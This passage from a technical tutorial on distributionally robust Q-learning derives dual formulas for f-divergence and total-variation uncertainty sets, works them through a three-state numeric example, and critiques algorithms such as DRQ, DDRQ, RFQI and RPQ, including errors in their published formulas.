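The same approach works for any f-divergence, a distance of the form $D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_p[f(q/p)]$ with $f$ convex and $f(1)=0$. The KL divergence is the case $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the general derivation:

1. Replace the unknown distribution by the ratio $t(s')=q(s')/p(s')$. The mean becomes $\mathbb{E}_p[tV]$, the limit on the distance becomes $\mathbb{E}_p[f(t)]\le\rho$, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 becomes $\mathbb{E}_p[t]=1$.
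2. Attach a price $\lambda\ge0$ to the distance limit and a price $\eta$ to the total probability, and add both constraints to the objective.
3. Exchange the minimum over $t$ and the maximum over the prices. The exchange is valid because the problem is convex and the nominal model lies strictly inside the ball.
4. Minimise over $t$ separately for each next state, which is now possible because the constraints that linked the states have become prices.

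The result is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\Big\{\eta-\lambda\rho-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta-V}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(x)=\max_{t\ge0}\{xt-f(t)\}.$$

We now have two scalars instead of one, but we can often eliminate one by hand. In the KL case, solving for $\eta$ gives the formula above, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, eliminate $\lambda$ for the whole Cressie-Read family. Its members have

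$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},$$

and the KL divergence is the limit as $k$ approaches 1. The choice $k=2$ gives $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, one version of the chi-square divergence. They state the dual for losses that an adversary wants to raise. With the signs reversed for values, and for $k>1$, it becomes

$$\min_{D_{f_k}(q\|p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-c_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\eta-V)_+^{k_*}\big]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\},$$

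where $c_k=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$, $k_*=k/(k-1)$, and $(x)_+$ means $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Only next states with values below $\eta$ contribute to the expectation. Liang and colleagues build this dual into a Q-learning target. Anyone working from their paper should know that the definition of the divergence printed there has the ratio of the two distributions upside down, whereas the dual belongs to Duchi and Namkoong's definition.

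For the chi-square case with radius 0.05, $c_2=\sqrt{1.1}\approx1.049$ and the best $\eta$ is about 18.2. The worst-case mean is 7.20 and the target 7.48. Since $\eta$ is above all three values, every next state counts, and the formula simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_p[V]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_p[V]}=8.2-\sqrt{0.1\times9.96}\approx7.20.$$

The chi-square target thus deducts an amount proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value, so an action with uncertain consequences loses more than a predictable one with the same mean. In the example, this form holds up to a radius of about 1.54, where the probability of the state worth 10 reaches zero in the worst case. For larger radii, *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) gives a version that caps the values at a threshold before computing the mean and variance. The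 paper defines the divergence without the factor of one half, so its radius of 0.1 equals 0.05 here.

### Total variation

The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move up to 0.1 of probability from the highest-value states to the lowest-value state. The probabilities in the example become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean falls to 7.2, and the target is 7.48.

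The dual formula is

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{\eta\ge\min V}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[\min(V,\eta)]-\rho\big(\eta-\min_{\tilde s}V(\tilde s)\big)\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the worst case. Capping the values at $\eta$ can only lower the mean. The capped values lie between the lowest value and $\eta$, so moving a fraction $\rho$ of the probability lowers their mean by at most $\rho$ times the difference between the two. In the example, the bound is 4.8 for $\eta=6$, 7.2 for $\eta=10$ and 7.0 for $\eta=12$. The best choice is $\eta=10$, the value of the state from which the adversary takes probability. Panaganti and colleagues write the same dual with a minimum and the signs reversed.

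The literature is inconsistent about a factor of two in this formula. Yang and colleagues multiply the radius by one half, which is correct because they measure distance as the full sum of absolute differences, 0.2 in the example. The 2024 paper by Wang, Zou and Wang also prints one half, but its definition of distance already includes that half, so the formula as printed would give 7.7 instead of 7.2.

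Wang and Zou show that the contamination set with parameter $R$ lies inside the total-variation ball of radius $R$. The total-variation set is therefore at least as conservative, since the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, but Wang and Zou mistakenly conclude that it is less conservative. Contamination takes a tenth of the probability from every outcome, which gives a worst-case value of 7.38, while the total-variation adversary takes the whole 0.1 from the best outcome, which gives 7.2.

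### Equal radii do not give equal protection

| Uncertainty set | Radius | Worst-case probabilities of 10, 6 and 0 | Worst-case mean | Robust target | Worst-case mean at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.1 | 0.630, 0.180, 0.190 | 7.38 | 7.64 | 7.38 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 7.20 | 7.48 | 7.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.069 | 0.551, 0.235, 0.214 | 6.92 | 7.23 | 6.63 |
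| Chi-square | 0.05 | 0.574, 0.244, 0.182 | 7.20 | 7.48 | 6.79 |

A radius of 0.1 lowers the mean by 0.82 under contamination and by almost twice as much under the KL divergence. The effect of a given radius also varies within the Cressie-Read family. Duchi and Namkoong note that the ball shrinks as $k$ grows at a fixed radius. At a radius of 0.05, the worst-case mean is 7.12 for KL and 7.20 for chi-square.

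Radii that match on one state-action pair can give different worst cases on another. In the table, a total-variation radius of 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 0.05 both give a worst-case mean of 7.20. Suppose another action leads to the same three states with probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, for a nominal mean of 9.82. The total-variation adversary again moves 0.1 of probability to the worst state, which reduces the mean to 8.82. The chi-square adversary can raise the probability of the worst state only from 0.01 to about 0.037, so the mean falls only to 9.46. The results differ because a given shift in probability uses up more of the chi-square radius when the bad outcome is rare, while the amount of the total-variation radius it uses does not depend on how rare the outcome is.

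General inequalities between distances are of limited help. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total-variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the KL ball of radius 0.069 fits inside a total-variation ball of radius 0.186. But the worst-case mean in that larger ball is 6.34, well below the KL ball's 6.92.

### States that the nominal model never visits

The adversaries also differ in which states they can send the agent to. The contamination and total variation adversaries can send it to any state in the problem, including states that the nominal model never reaches from the current one. The KL and Cressie-Read adversaries with $k>1$, as Duchi and Namkoong define them, can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible under the nominal model.

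Suppose the problem also contains a state worth −10, to which the nominal model assigns zero probability after this action. The contamination mean drops from 7.38 to 6.38 and the total-variation mean from 7.2 to 6.2. The KL and chi-square means stay at 6.92 and 7.20. The KL mean, previously the lowest of the four, is now higher than the contamination and total-variation means.

This can change the agent's choice. In the example without the state worth −10, a second action could also give a reward of 1 but lead with certainty to a state worth 7.8. Under contamination or total variation with radius 0.1, the second action's worst-case mean is $0.9\times7.8=7.02$, so the agent keeps to the original action, as it would with the ordinary target. Under KL or chi-square, the second action keeps its full 7.8 because it has only one possible outcome, so there are no probabilities to shift, and the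 agent switches to it.

When a simulator has no randomness, as in Cart-Pole, a KL or chi-square ball of any radius contains only the nominal model. The robust target then equals the ordinary one, so the agent gets no protection against changes such as a longer pole. To get that protection, a designer has to either add noise to the simulator or use a distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, that allows next states the nominal model never produces.

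Total variation avoids this weakness but creates another problem for an agent that learns only from its own experience. The worst case may depend on the value of a state that the agent never reaches in the nominal environment. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this problem "support shift". Yang and colleagues rule it out by defining their ball to include only distributions over next states that the nominal model allows. The minimum in the formula is then taken over those states alone, but the set no longer protects against transitions to other states.

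### The lowest value and the fail state

The contamination and total-variation formulas both contain $\min_{\tilde s}V(\tilde s)$, the lowest value of any state. In a small problem, the program can compute it from the table of Q-values. When the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles, there is no such table, so the program would have to minimise the neural network's output over all possible inputs. The minimum might well fall on an input that corresponds to no real state, where the network's output is arbitrary. The lowest value in a random batch is easy to compute, but it is usually too high and changes from batch to batch.

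Wang and Zou replace the minimum with a smooth approximation when they move from tables to linear function approximation. In terms of rewards, the smoothed minimum is $-\tfrac1\varrho\log\sum_{\tilde s}e^{-\varrho V(\tilde s)}$, which approaches the true minimum as $\varrho$ grows. It has a usable gradient, but computing it still requires summing over every state.

Panaganti and colleagues, who describe the search for the minimum as infeasible with function approximation, remove it with an assumption. They suppose that the problem has a fail state, in which every reward is 0 and from which no action leads out under any model in the uncertainty set. Its value is exactly 0. Since they also assume that rewards are never negative, no state can be worth less, and the unknown minimum becomes a known constant. The total-variation target is then

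$$y_{\mathrm{rob}}=r+\gamma\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\eta-V)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

With $\eta=10$, the expression in braces is $9-(0.2\times4+0.1\times10)=7.2$, as before. Every remaining quantity concerns next states that the nominal model produces. The best $\eta$ still differs between state-action pairs.

We can rewrite the maximum as $1-\rho$ times the mean over the worst $1-\rho$ of nominal outcomes. In the example, keeping only the worst 90 per cent removes probability 0.1 from the value 10, leaving 0.6. The mean of the remaining outcomes is $(0.6\times10+0.2\times6)/0.9=8$, and $0.9\times8=7.2$. So the total-variation target with a fail state lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, as contamination does, and also leaves out the best tenth of outcomes. Only this second effect depends on how risky the action is.

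Panaganti and colleagues do not consider the assumption very restrictive, citing a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. Cart-Pole also satisfies it, because the reward is 0 once the pole has fallen. A task that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal does not, because a state with zero reward forever would be the best state. If the lowest true value were 3 and the program used 0, the total-variation target in a case like the example would be about 0.27 too low.

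The fail state also makes the adversary very powerful. With a radius of 0.1, the uncertainty set includes a model in which a robot collapses with probability at least 0.1 at every step, whatever its posture. That robot stays up for at most ten steps on average, which is a fifth of a second if the controller acts 50 times a second. When time steps are short, even a radius that sounds small can therefore allow for an unrealistically fragile robot.

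The 2024 paper on interactive data collection weakens the assumption, requiring only that the lowest robust value be zero, whether or not the state with that value is a trap. It also notes that such an assumption is not restrictive in the ordinary, non-robust problem. This is because an extra state that the nominal model never enters doesn't affect ordinary Q-values. In the robust problem, however, the adversary can send the agent there. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) treats fail states as a standard assumption and needs them only for total variation. According to the paper, without fail states, support shift rules out an efficient algorithm in its setting.

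### Adding a fixed correction to the ordinary target

Roy and colleagues describe the uncertainty set by the changes it allows. Every model in it has the form $p+x$, where the vector $x$ lists the change in each next state's probability and belongs to a confidence region $U$ that the designer chooses. The mean under such a model is the nominal mean plus $\sum_{\tilde s} x(\tilde s)V(\tilde s)$. The observed next state can therefore stand in for the nominal part, and the program adds a separate correction for the worst change:

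$$y_{\mathrm{rob}}=r+\gamma V(s')+\gamma\min_{x\in U}\sum_{\tilde s}x(\tilde s)\,V(\tilde s).$$

The "support-function correction" is named after a set's support function, which gives the best value of a linear expression over that set. Roy and colleagues give ellipsoids and parallelepipeds as examples of $U$. Suppose the region allows changes that sum to zero and whose absolute values sum to at most 0.2, and that the highest and lowest state values are 10 and 0. The worst change moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst. The correction to the mean is then −1, and the result is 7.2, the same as for total variation.

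The agreement is partly luck. A valid change must keep every probability between 0 and 1, but the agent can't check this without knowing the nominal probabilities. Roy and colleagues therefore drop the requirement and minimise over a larger proxy region. For an action that leads with certainty to the state worth 0, the correction is still −1, so the computed worst-case mean is −1, although no state is worth less than 0. This mean comes from giving the best state a probability of −0.1 and the worst a probability of 1.1. Wang and Zou criticise this relaxation as pessimistic, and it also forces a limit on the discount factor in the convergence proof.

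If the designer uses the same proxy region for every state and action, the correction is the same constant in every label. Like the constant in the contamination formula, it has no effect on which policy is best. Here the discount factor also stays the same, so in a problem that never ends, the "robust" policy is the ordinary one with lower Q-values. For the correction to matter, the region has to be larger for some actions than for others. Roy and colleagues' definition allows this, but their simplest example uses a ball of the same size everywhere. In tasks with episodes, leaving the correction out of the final label penalizes every additional step, which can change the policy for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

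### Losing control of the next action

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, worry about something other than wrong transition probabilities. They have in mind systems such as power grids, where an attacker or a fault may occasionally take over the controls. If this happens in the next state with probability $\varkappa$, and the attacker then picks the action that is worst for the agent, the target is

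$$y_{\mathrm{rob}}=r+\gamma\Big((1-\varkappa)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\varkappa\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

In deep Q-learning, the frozen network would supply both terms. It already computes the value of every action in $s'$, so finding the minimum takes almost no extra computation and requires no search over states. The formula is linear in the nominal probabilities, so one observed next state is enough. The agent does not have to experience an attack during training, but the designer has to know or estimate $\varkappa$.

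This target also requires the worst action's value in each next state. Suppose these values are 4, 3 and 0 in the example, with a mean of 3.4 under the nominal probabilities. For $\varkappa=0.1$, the mean value of the next state is $0.9\times8.2+0.1\times3.4=7.72$ and the target is 7.95. The contamination target for the same probability was lower, at 7.64, because contamination sends the agent straight to the worst state, while Klima's attacker can only choose the worst action in whichever state the agent reaches.

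The general version of the method allows several possible controllers, each with its own probability of being in control. One of them might choose actions at random, to represent a malfunction instead of an attack. The transition probabilities are always those of the training environment. If all the actions in the next state are equally good, the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, however inaccurate the simulator is.

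## Why is one observed transition not enough?

The dual formulas require expectations under the nominal model, but each entry in the replay buffer holds only one next state. When states are continuous, the same state-action pair almost never occurs twice. The simplest robust label is the plug-in target, which puts the observed next state into the dual formula as if it were the whole distribution. Unlike the errors in ordinary labels, the errors in plug-in targets do not cancel on average for most uncertainty sets.

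### The robustness disappears

With a single next state $s'$, the expectation in the Cressie-Read dual becomes the value of one outcome, and the power and the root cancel:

$$\max_\eta\big\{\eta-c_k\,(\eta-V(s'))_+\big\}.$$

As a function of $\eta$, the expression has slope 1 below $V(s')$ and slope $1-c_k$ above it, which is negative for any positive radius. The maximum is therefore at $\eta=V(s')$, and the target is $r+\gamma V(s')$, which, as Liang and colleagues point out, is the ordinary target. It does not depend on the radius, so an agent trained with a radius of 5 learns the same policy as one trained with a radius of 0. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, show the same for the KL divergence, where the one-sample dual is $V(s')-\beta\rho$, which is largest at $\beta=0$.

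In both cases the ball is in effect centred on a single observed outcome, so it has only one member, as it does for a deterministic simulator.

Total variation keeps part of its robustness when only one transition is observed. In the earlier example, the next state is worth 10, 6 or 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a radius of 0.1 and a known lowest value of 0, the one-sample expression $(1-\rho)\eta-(\eta-V(s'))_+$ peaks at $\eta=V(s')$, where it equals $0.9\,V(s')$. The three possible results are therefore 9, 5.4 and 0, and their average is 7.38, compared with a correct worst-case mean of 7.2.

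The contamination set with $R=0.1$ also gave 7.38, because its label is $0.9\,V(s')$ when the lowest value is 0. An agent that optimises the total-variation dual separately for each transition is training against the contamination set, so it loses the part of the total-variation target that depends on how risky the action is.

One observed transition is enough for R-contamination if the lowest value is known, because the target is linear in the nominal probabilities. If the program has to estimate the lowest value, it uses the same estimate in every label, so averaging over more transitions does not remove the estimate's error.

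### Why the labels come out too high

Write $h(\eta,s')$ for the dual expression with one next state. For any fixed $\eta$, $h(\eta,s')$ is at most $\max_{\eta'}h(\eta',s')$. This remains true after averaging over next states, and it holds for every $\eta$, including the best one. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\max_\eta h(\eta,s')\Big]\ \ge\ \max_\eta\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[h(\eta,s')\big].$$

The mean of the maxima is at least the maximum of the mean, because it can use a different $\eta$ for each next state instead of one $\eta$ for all of them. In the total-variation example, the separate maxima use $\eta=10$, 6 and 0, while the maximum of the mean uses $\eta=10$ throughout. The plug-in error therefore makes the agent less cautious than the chosen radius implies.

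For total variation, a one-sample estimate is unbiased as long as $\eta$ does not depend on the next state, because the expression is then linear in the probabilities. The KL and Cressie-Read formulas apply a logarithm or a root after taking the expectation, so their one-sample estimates are biased even when the dual variable is correct. With the earlier radius of 0.069 and the correct $\beta=10$, the one-sample KL expression is $V(s')-0.69$, which averages 7.51 instead of the worst-case mean of 6.92. With the chi-square radius of 0.05 and the correct $\eta$ of about 18.2, the one-sample average is 7.71 instead of 7.20.

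Using several next states from the same state-action pair reduces the error. The chi-square target with this radius subtracts about 0.316 times the standard deviation of the next-state value from its mean. The standard deviation of the observed values is 0 with one observation and averages 1.38 with two and 2.19 with four, while the true standard deviation is 3.16. The average plug-in value therefore falls from 8.20 with one observation to 7.76 with two and 7.51 with four, and it approaches 7.20 as the number of observations grows.

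One could also subtract a safety margin. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) suggests this for KL, with a margin of roughly $\beta\sqrt{\log(1/\xi)/m}$ for $m$ next states and an allowed failure probability $\xi$. With $\beta=10$, $m=100$ and $\xi=0.05$, the margin is 1.7. The robust target is only 1.28 below the nominal mean, so at this sample size the margin would lower the target more than the uncertainty set does.

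### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Liu and colleagues remove the bias by drawing a random number of next states. Their method needs a simulator that can start from the same state and action as often as required. For each state-action pair, it does the following:

1. Draw a level $N$ from $0,1,2,\ldots$, where level $n$ has probability $p_n=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$.
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ next states from the simulator.
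3. Solve the dual problem three times: with all the next states, with the odd-numbered half and with the even-numbered half.
4. Subtract the average of the two half-sample results from the full-sample result. Call the difference $\Delta_N$.
5. Use $V(s'_1)+\Delta_N/p_N$ as the estimate of the worst-case mean, where $s'_1$ is the first next state drawn.

To see why this works, let $F_m$ be the average plug-in value with $m$ next states. The average of $\Delta_n$ is $F_{2^{n+1}}-F_{2^n}$, the change from doubling the sample. Level $n$ occurs with probability $p_n$, so dividing by $p_n$ gives each change its full weight. The average estimate is then

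$$F_1+(F_2-F_1)+(F_4-F_2)+(F_8-F_4)+\cdots,$$

which equals the plug-in value for an infinite sample, the correct answer. Liu and colleagues prove this for KL and state that it extends to other f-divergences. In the chi-square example the sum begins $8.20-0.44-0.26$ and ends at 7.20.

The resulting estimates are noisy. With $\varepsilon=5/8$, the algorithm draws only two next states in 62.5 per cent of updates. If the first is worth 0 and the second 10, the chi-square correction is $-1.58/0.625=-2.53$. The estimate is then also $-2.53$, although no state is worth less than 0. If the state worth 10 comes first, the estimate is 7.47.

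The choice of $\varepsilon$ also determines the expected number of next states per update, which is $2\varepsilon/(2\varepsilon-1)$ when $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half and infinite otherwise. Liu and colleagues' proof covers only values below one half. In their inventory experiment, $\varepsilon=0.49$ used about 2.96 million samples, while $\varepsilon=0.6$, outside that range, used 0.82 million and found the same policy. Wang and colleagues later extended the analysis to values between 1/2 and 3/4. Their recommended value of 5/8 requires an average of five next states per update, plus five rewards because they treat the reward as uncertain too. Above 3/4, large samples are so rare that dividing by their probability means the bound on the variance no longer holds.

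Other methods accept a small bias to save samples. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) draws a fixed number of next states for each update. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) modifies the multilevel estimator, on the grounds that the plain version can need too many samples and that exact unbiasedness is unnecessary. None of these methods helps an agent that has only recorded data or learns on a physical robot.

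### DRQ: learning the averages as well

DRQ (distributionally robust Q-learning with single trajectory), the algorithm by Liang and colleagues, learns from one continuous run of the nominal environment. It builds up over time the averages that a single transition cannot supply. For each state-action pair it stores a Q-value, a dual variable $\eta$ and two running averages, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. After observing a next state with value $V(s')$, it makes these updates:

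$$Z_1\leftarrow(1-\zeta_1)Z_1+\zeta_1(\eta-V(s'))_+^{k_*},$$

$$Z_2\leftarrow(1-\zeta_1)Z_2+\zeta_1(\eta-V(s'))_+^{k_*-1},$$

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+\zeta_2\big(1-c_kZ_1^{1/k_*-1}Z_2\big),$$

$$Q\leftarrow(1-\zeta_3)Q+\zeta_3\big(r+\gamma(\eta-c_kZ_1^{1/k_*})\big).$$

For chi-square, $k_*=2$, so $Z_2$ estimates the average amount by which the next-state value falls short of $\eta$, and $Z_1$ estimates the average of the squared shortfall. The bracket in the third line is the derivative of the dual expression, so the update moves $\eta$ towards the value that maximizes that expression. The last line takes the square root of the stored average $Z_1$ instead of a single observation. In the example with radius 0.05, the updates settle at $\eta\approx18.2$, $Z_1\approx109.6$ and $Z_2\approx9.98$, where the derivative is zero and the target is the correct 7.48.

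The step sizes $\zeta_1$, $\zeta_2$ and $\zeta_3$ must shrink at different rates. Liang and colleagues give $1/(1+n^{0.6})$, $1/(1+n^{0.8})$ and $1/(1+n)$ as an example, where $n$ counts the updates. At $n=10{,}000$ these are about 1/250, 1/1,600 and 1/10,000, so the averages adjust while $\eta$ barely moves, and $\eta$ adjusts while the Q-values barely move. Liang and colleagues prove that, with tables and suitable step sizes, all four quantities converge to the correct values. The formal condition in the appendix lists the step sizes in the wrong order, so the example is the safer guide for implementing DRQ.

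Liang and colleagues also compared how many samples the methods needed on an option-pricing problem with 602 states. DRQ needed about 100,000 samples to reach the robust value, and Liu and colleagues' method needed about 10 million. But Liang and colleagues ran that method with $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the expected sample size is infinite, so the comparison does not cover Wang and colleagues' version, which needs fewer samples. An algorithm that first estimated all the transition probabilities needed fewer than 10,000 samples, which suggests that DRQ's advantage is avoiding a stored model rather than using less data.

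### DDRQ: the deep version

DDRQ (deep distributionally robust Q-learning) replaces the tables with networks. A Q-network predicts Q-values, and a dual network predicts $\eta$ for each state and action. Each has two layers of 120 units and a slowly updated target copy. The algorithm draws batches of 4,096 transitions from a replay buffer. It trains the Q-network to reduce the squared robust TD error and the dual network to raise the robust target. The dual network's learning rate is ten times higher so that it learns faster than the Q-network.

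DDRQ drops the averages $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Without $Z_1$, it has to take the root for each transition separately, which raises the target. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the averages may bias the dual variable $\eta$, but argue that this could lower the target further, which they describe as a robust update strategy. A wrong $\eta$ does lower the dual expression when its expectations are exact, whereas DDRQ uses one transition at a time.

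The experiments use chi-square with a radius of 0.3, for which $c_2\approx1.265$. With the root applied to each transition, the dual network maximises the average of $\eta-1.265\,(\eta-V(s'))_+$. In the running example, the best $\eta$ is 10 and the result is 7.72. The correct chi-square worst case is 5.76 and the nominal mean is 8.2, so most of the intended robustness is missing. The 7.72 is the mean of the worst 79 per cent of outcomes, since $1/1.265\approx0.79$. This version of DDRQ would therefore still be risk-averse, but it would optimise a mild conditional value at risk instead of the chi-square target. More data would not close the gap, and neither would a larger batch, because its transitions come from different state-action pairs. A closer translation of DRQ would need another network to predict $Z_1$.

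The published pseudocode for DDRQ has a separate problem. Its target, $r-\gamma c_k(\eta-V(s'))_+^{k_*}$, omits the root and the term $+\gamma\eta$ that appear in DRQ. If the pseudocode were implemented as written, the dual network would maximise this target by making $\eta$ lower than every next-state value, leaving only the immediate reward as the label. In Cart-Pole that label is 1 for every action that keeps the pole up, so the agent would learn almost nothing about the future. The code behind the experiments presumably uses a different formula, but the paper does not give it.

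### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) learns the dual variable as a function $g(s,a)$. Panaganti and colleagues designed it for total variation with a fail state, and it uses only a fixed dataset of transitions. It starts from $Q_0=0$, and each round has two steps.

1. With the current $Q_k$ held fixed, find the function $g_k$ that minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\big(g(s_i,a_i)-V_k(s'_i)\big)_+-(1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i)\Big],$$

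where $M$ is the number of transitions and $V_k(s')=\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$.

2. Fit $Q_{k+1}$ by least squares to the labels

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\Big((1-\rho)\,g_k(s_i,a_i)-\big(g_k(s_i,a_i)-V_k(s'_i)\big)_+\Big).$$

After the last round, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The function $g$ takes the state and action as input, but not the next state. Its dual variable can therefore differ between state-action pairs, as rectangularity allows, but not between outcomes of the same pair. Panaganti and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on $g$, minimising this one loss is equivalent to solving the dual problem separately for every pair.

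The loss in the first step is the standard loss for estimating a quantile, up to a term that does not involve $g$. For a radius of 0.1, $g$ estimates the 90th percentile of the next-state value, which is 10 in the example. Before discounting and adding the reward, the labels for next states worth 10, 6 and 0 are 9, 5 and −1. Their average is $0.7\times9+0.2\times5-0.1\times1=7.2$, the correct value. The separate optimisation gave labels of 9, 5.4 and 0. Each RFQI label still uses one next state, and fitting the labels with the ordinary squared loss averages them.

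An inaccurate $g$ lowers the target, but by different amounts depending on whether $g$ is too high or too low. If $g$ is 12 instead of 10, the worst-case mean drops from 7.2 to 7.0. If $g$ is 6, the worst-case mean drops to 4.8.

A dual network that memorises the data makes the opposite mistake. If every state-action pair occurs only once, a large enough network can set $g(s_i,a_i)=V_k(s'_i)$ for each transition. The labels then return to 9, 5.4 and 0, and the average to 7.38. RFQI therefore works only if the dual network generalises across similar states and actions. The dual network in the experiments has two layers of 64 units, much smaller than the Q-networks' layers of 400 and 300. This may limit memorisation, but training drew half a million batches of 1,000 from a file of one million transitions, so it used each transition hundreds of times. Checking the dual loss on held-out transitions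 would reveal the problem.

Panaganti and colleagues implemented RFQI by adding the dual network to batch-constrained Q-learning and changing its target. Batch-constrained Q-learning is an existing method for fixed datasets that considers only actions similar to those in the data. For each batch, the robust version updates the dual network, computes the labels and then updates the Q-networks, so $g$ is never fully optimised for the current Q-values. They chose the radius by searching from 0.2 to 0.6 and picked the better of two pairs of learning rates.

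### A penalty instead of a radius

RFQI does not extend directly to KL or chi-square if we keep the one-variable dual formulas, because of the logarithm and the root. These appear when we eliminate the price $\lambda$ on the distance limit. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, avoid this step by letting the designer fix $\lambda$. The adversary may then choose any distribution over outcomes that the nominal model allows, but the distance counts as a cost:

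$$\min_q\big\{\mathbb{E}_q[V]+\lambda D_f(q\,\|\,p)\big\}=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta-V}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalises changes to the model more heavily and makes the target less cautious. The right-hand side is linear in the nominal probabilities for any fixed $\eta$, so RFQI's two steps can be used here too. The algorithm, RPQ (robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration), first finds the function $g$ that minimises the average of $\lambda f^*((g-V)/\lambda)-g$. It then fits the Q-function to the labels $r+\gamma\big(g-\lambda f^*((g-V)/\lambda)\big)$.

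For chi-square, the expression in the label simplifies to

$$V(s')-\frac{(g-V(s'))^2}{2\lambda},$$

as long as no next-state value exceeds $g$ by more than $\lambda$. The best $g$ is the nominal mean, 8.2, so the penalised target deducts the variance divided by $2\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$, the three results are 9.68, 5.52 and −6.72, and their average is 7.20. This is unbiased but noisier than the ordinary labels. KL labels can be noisier still, because they contain $e^{(g-V)/\lambda}$, which becomes very large when $\lambda$ is small compared with the differences in value.

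The 2024 paper calls the penalised problem an equivalent form of the robust Markov decision process, which is misleading if it suggests that one $\lambda$ corresponds to one radius. With $\lambda=5$, the worst distribution for the action above lies at a chi-square distance of about 0.20 from the nominal one. For the safer action earlier, with probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the distance is 0.026. A fixed radius of 0.05 deducts 1.00 from the first action's mean and 0.36 from the second's, while the penalty deducts 1.00 and 0.13. The penalty deducts less from predictable actions than the fixed radius does, so it can lead to a different policy.

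A penalised value of 7.20 guarantees a mean of at least 7.20 minus $\lambda$ times the model's distance, for example 6.95 at a distance of 0.05. So 7.20 itself is not a lower bound on the mean for every model in a ball.

The same paper proposes HyTQ (hybrid robust total-variation-regularised Q-iteration), which combines stored transitions with new ones from the nominal environment. It applies to undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, and it trains a dual function $g$ with values between 0 and $\lambda$. Its target can be rewritten as $r+\min(V(s'),g(s,a))$, and its dual loss is minus the average of that minimum. Raising $g$ never increases this loss, so setting $g=\lambda$ everywhere always minimises it. The dual network is therefore unnecessary, because the target can be $r+\min(V(s'),\lambda)$, which caps the next-state value at $\lambda$ and needs only one next state. If no state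 is worth more than $\lambda$, this is the ordinary target.

A method can also keep the radius by learning two dual functions, $\lambda(s,a)$ and $\eta(s,a)$. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) does this for total variation, chi-square and KL. It leaves the expectation outside the other operations, so single transitions suffice. For chi-square with radius 0.05, the two functions would be about 10 and 8.2 in the example, and the labels would average the correct 7.20. The signs in the printed dual loss are inconsistent, so an implementation should start from the general two-variable dual. The paper's agent also collects its own data. It keeps every Q-function whose squared robust TD error is close to the lowest found, and acts on the one that predicts the highest return. Ordinary gradient training maintains one network rather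 than a set of candidates, so adapting this part to deep Q-learning would require further approximation.

### Choosing between the repairs

| Method | Data access | Extra learned functions | Added settings besides radius or penalty | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | Simulator that can repeat any state and action | None | Sampling parameter $\varepsilon$ | None, but noisy labels |
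| DRQ | One continuous run | Three tables | Divergence parameter $k$, two step sizes | Disappears in the limit |
| DDRQ | Replay buffer | Dual network and its target copy | $k$, dual learning rate, target update rate | Upward, from taking the root per transition |
| RFQI | Fixed file of transitions | One dual network | Dual network size and learning rate | Downward if $g$ is inaccurate, upward if it memorises |
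| RPQ | Fixed file of transitions | One dual function | Choice of divergence, dual function class | As for RFQI |
| Two dual functions (Ghosh and colleagues) | New transitions from the nominal environment | Two dual functions | Dual function class, tolerance for keeping Q-functions | Error in the dual functions |
| R-contamination | Single transitions | None | None | None if the lowest value is known |

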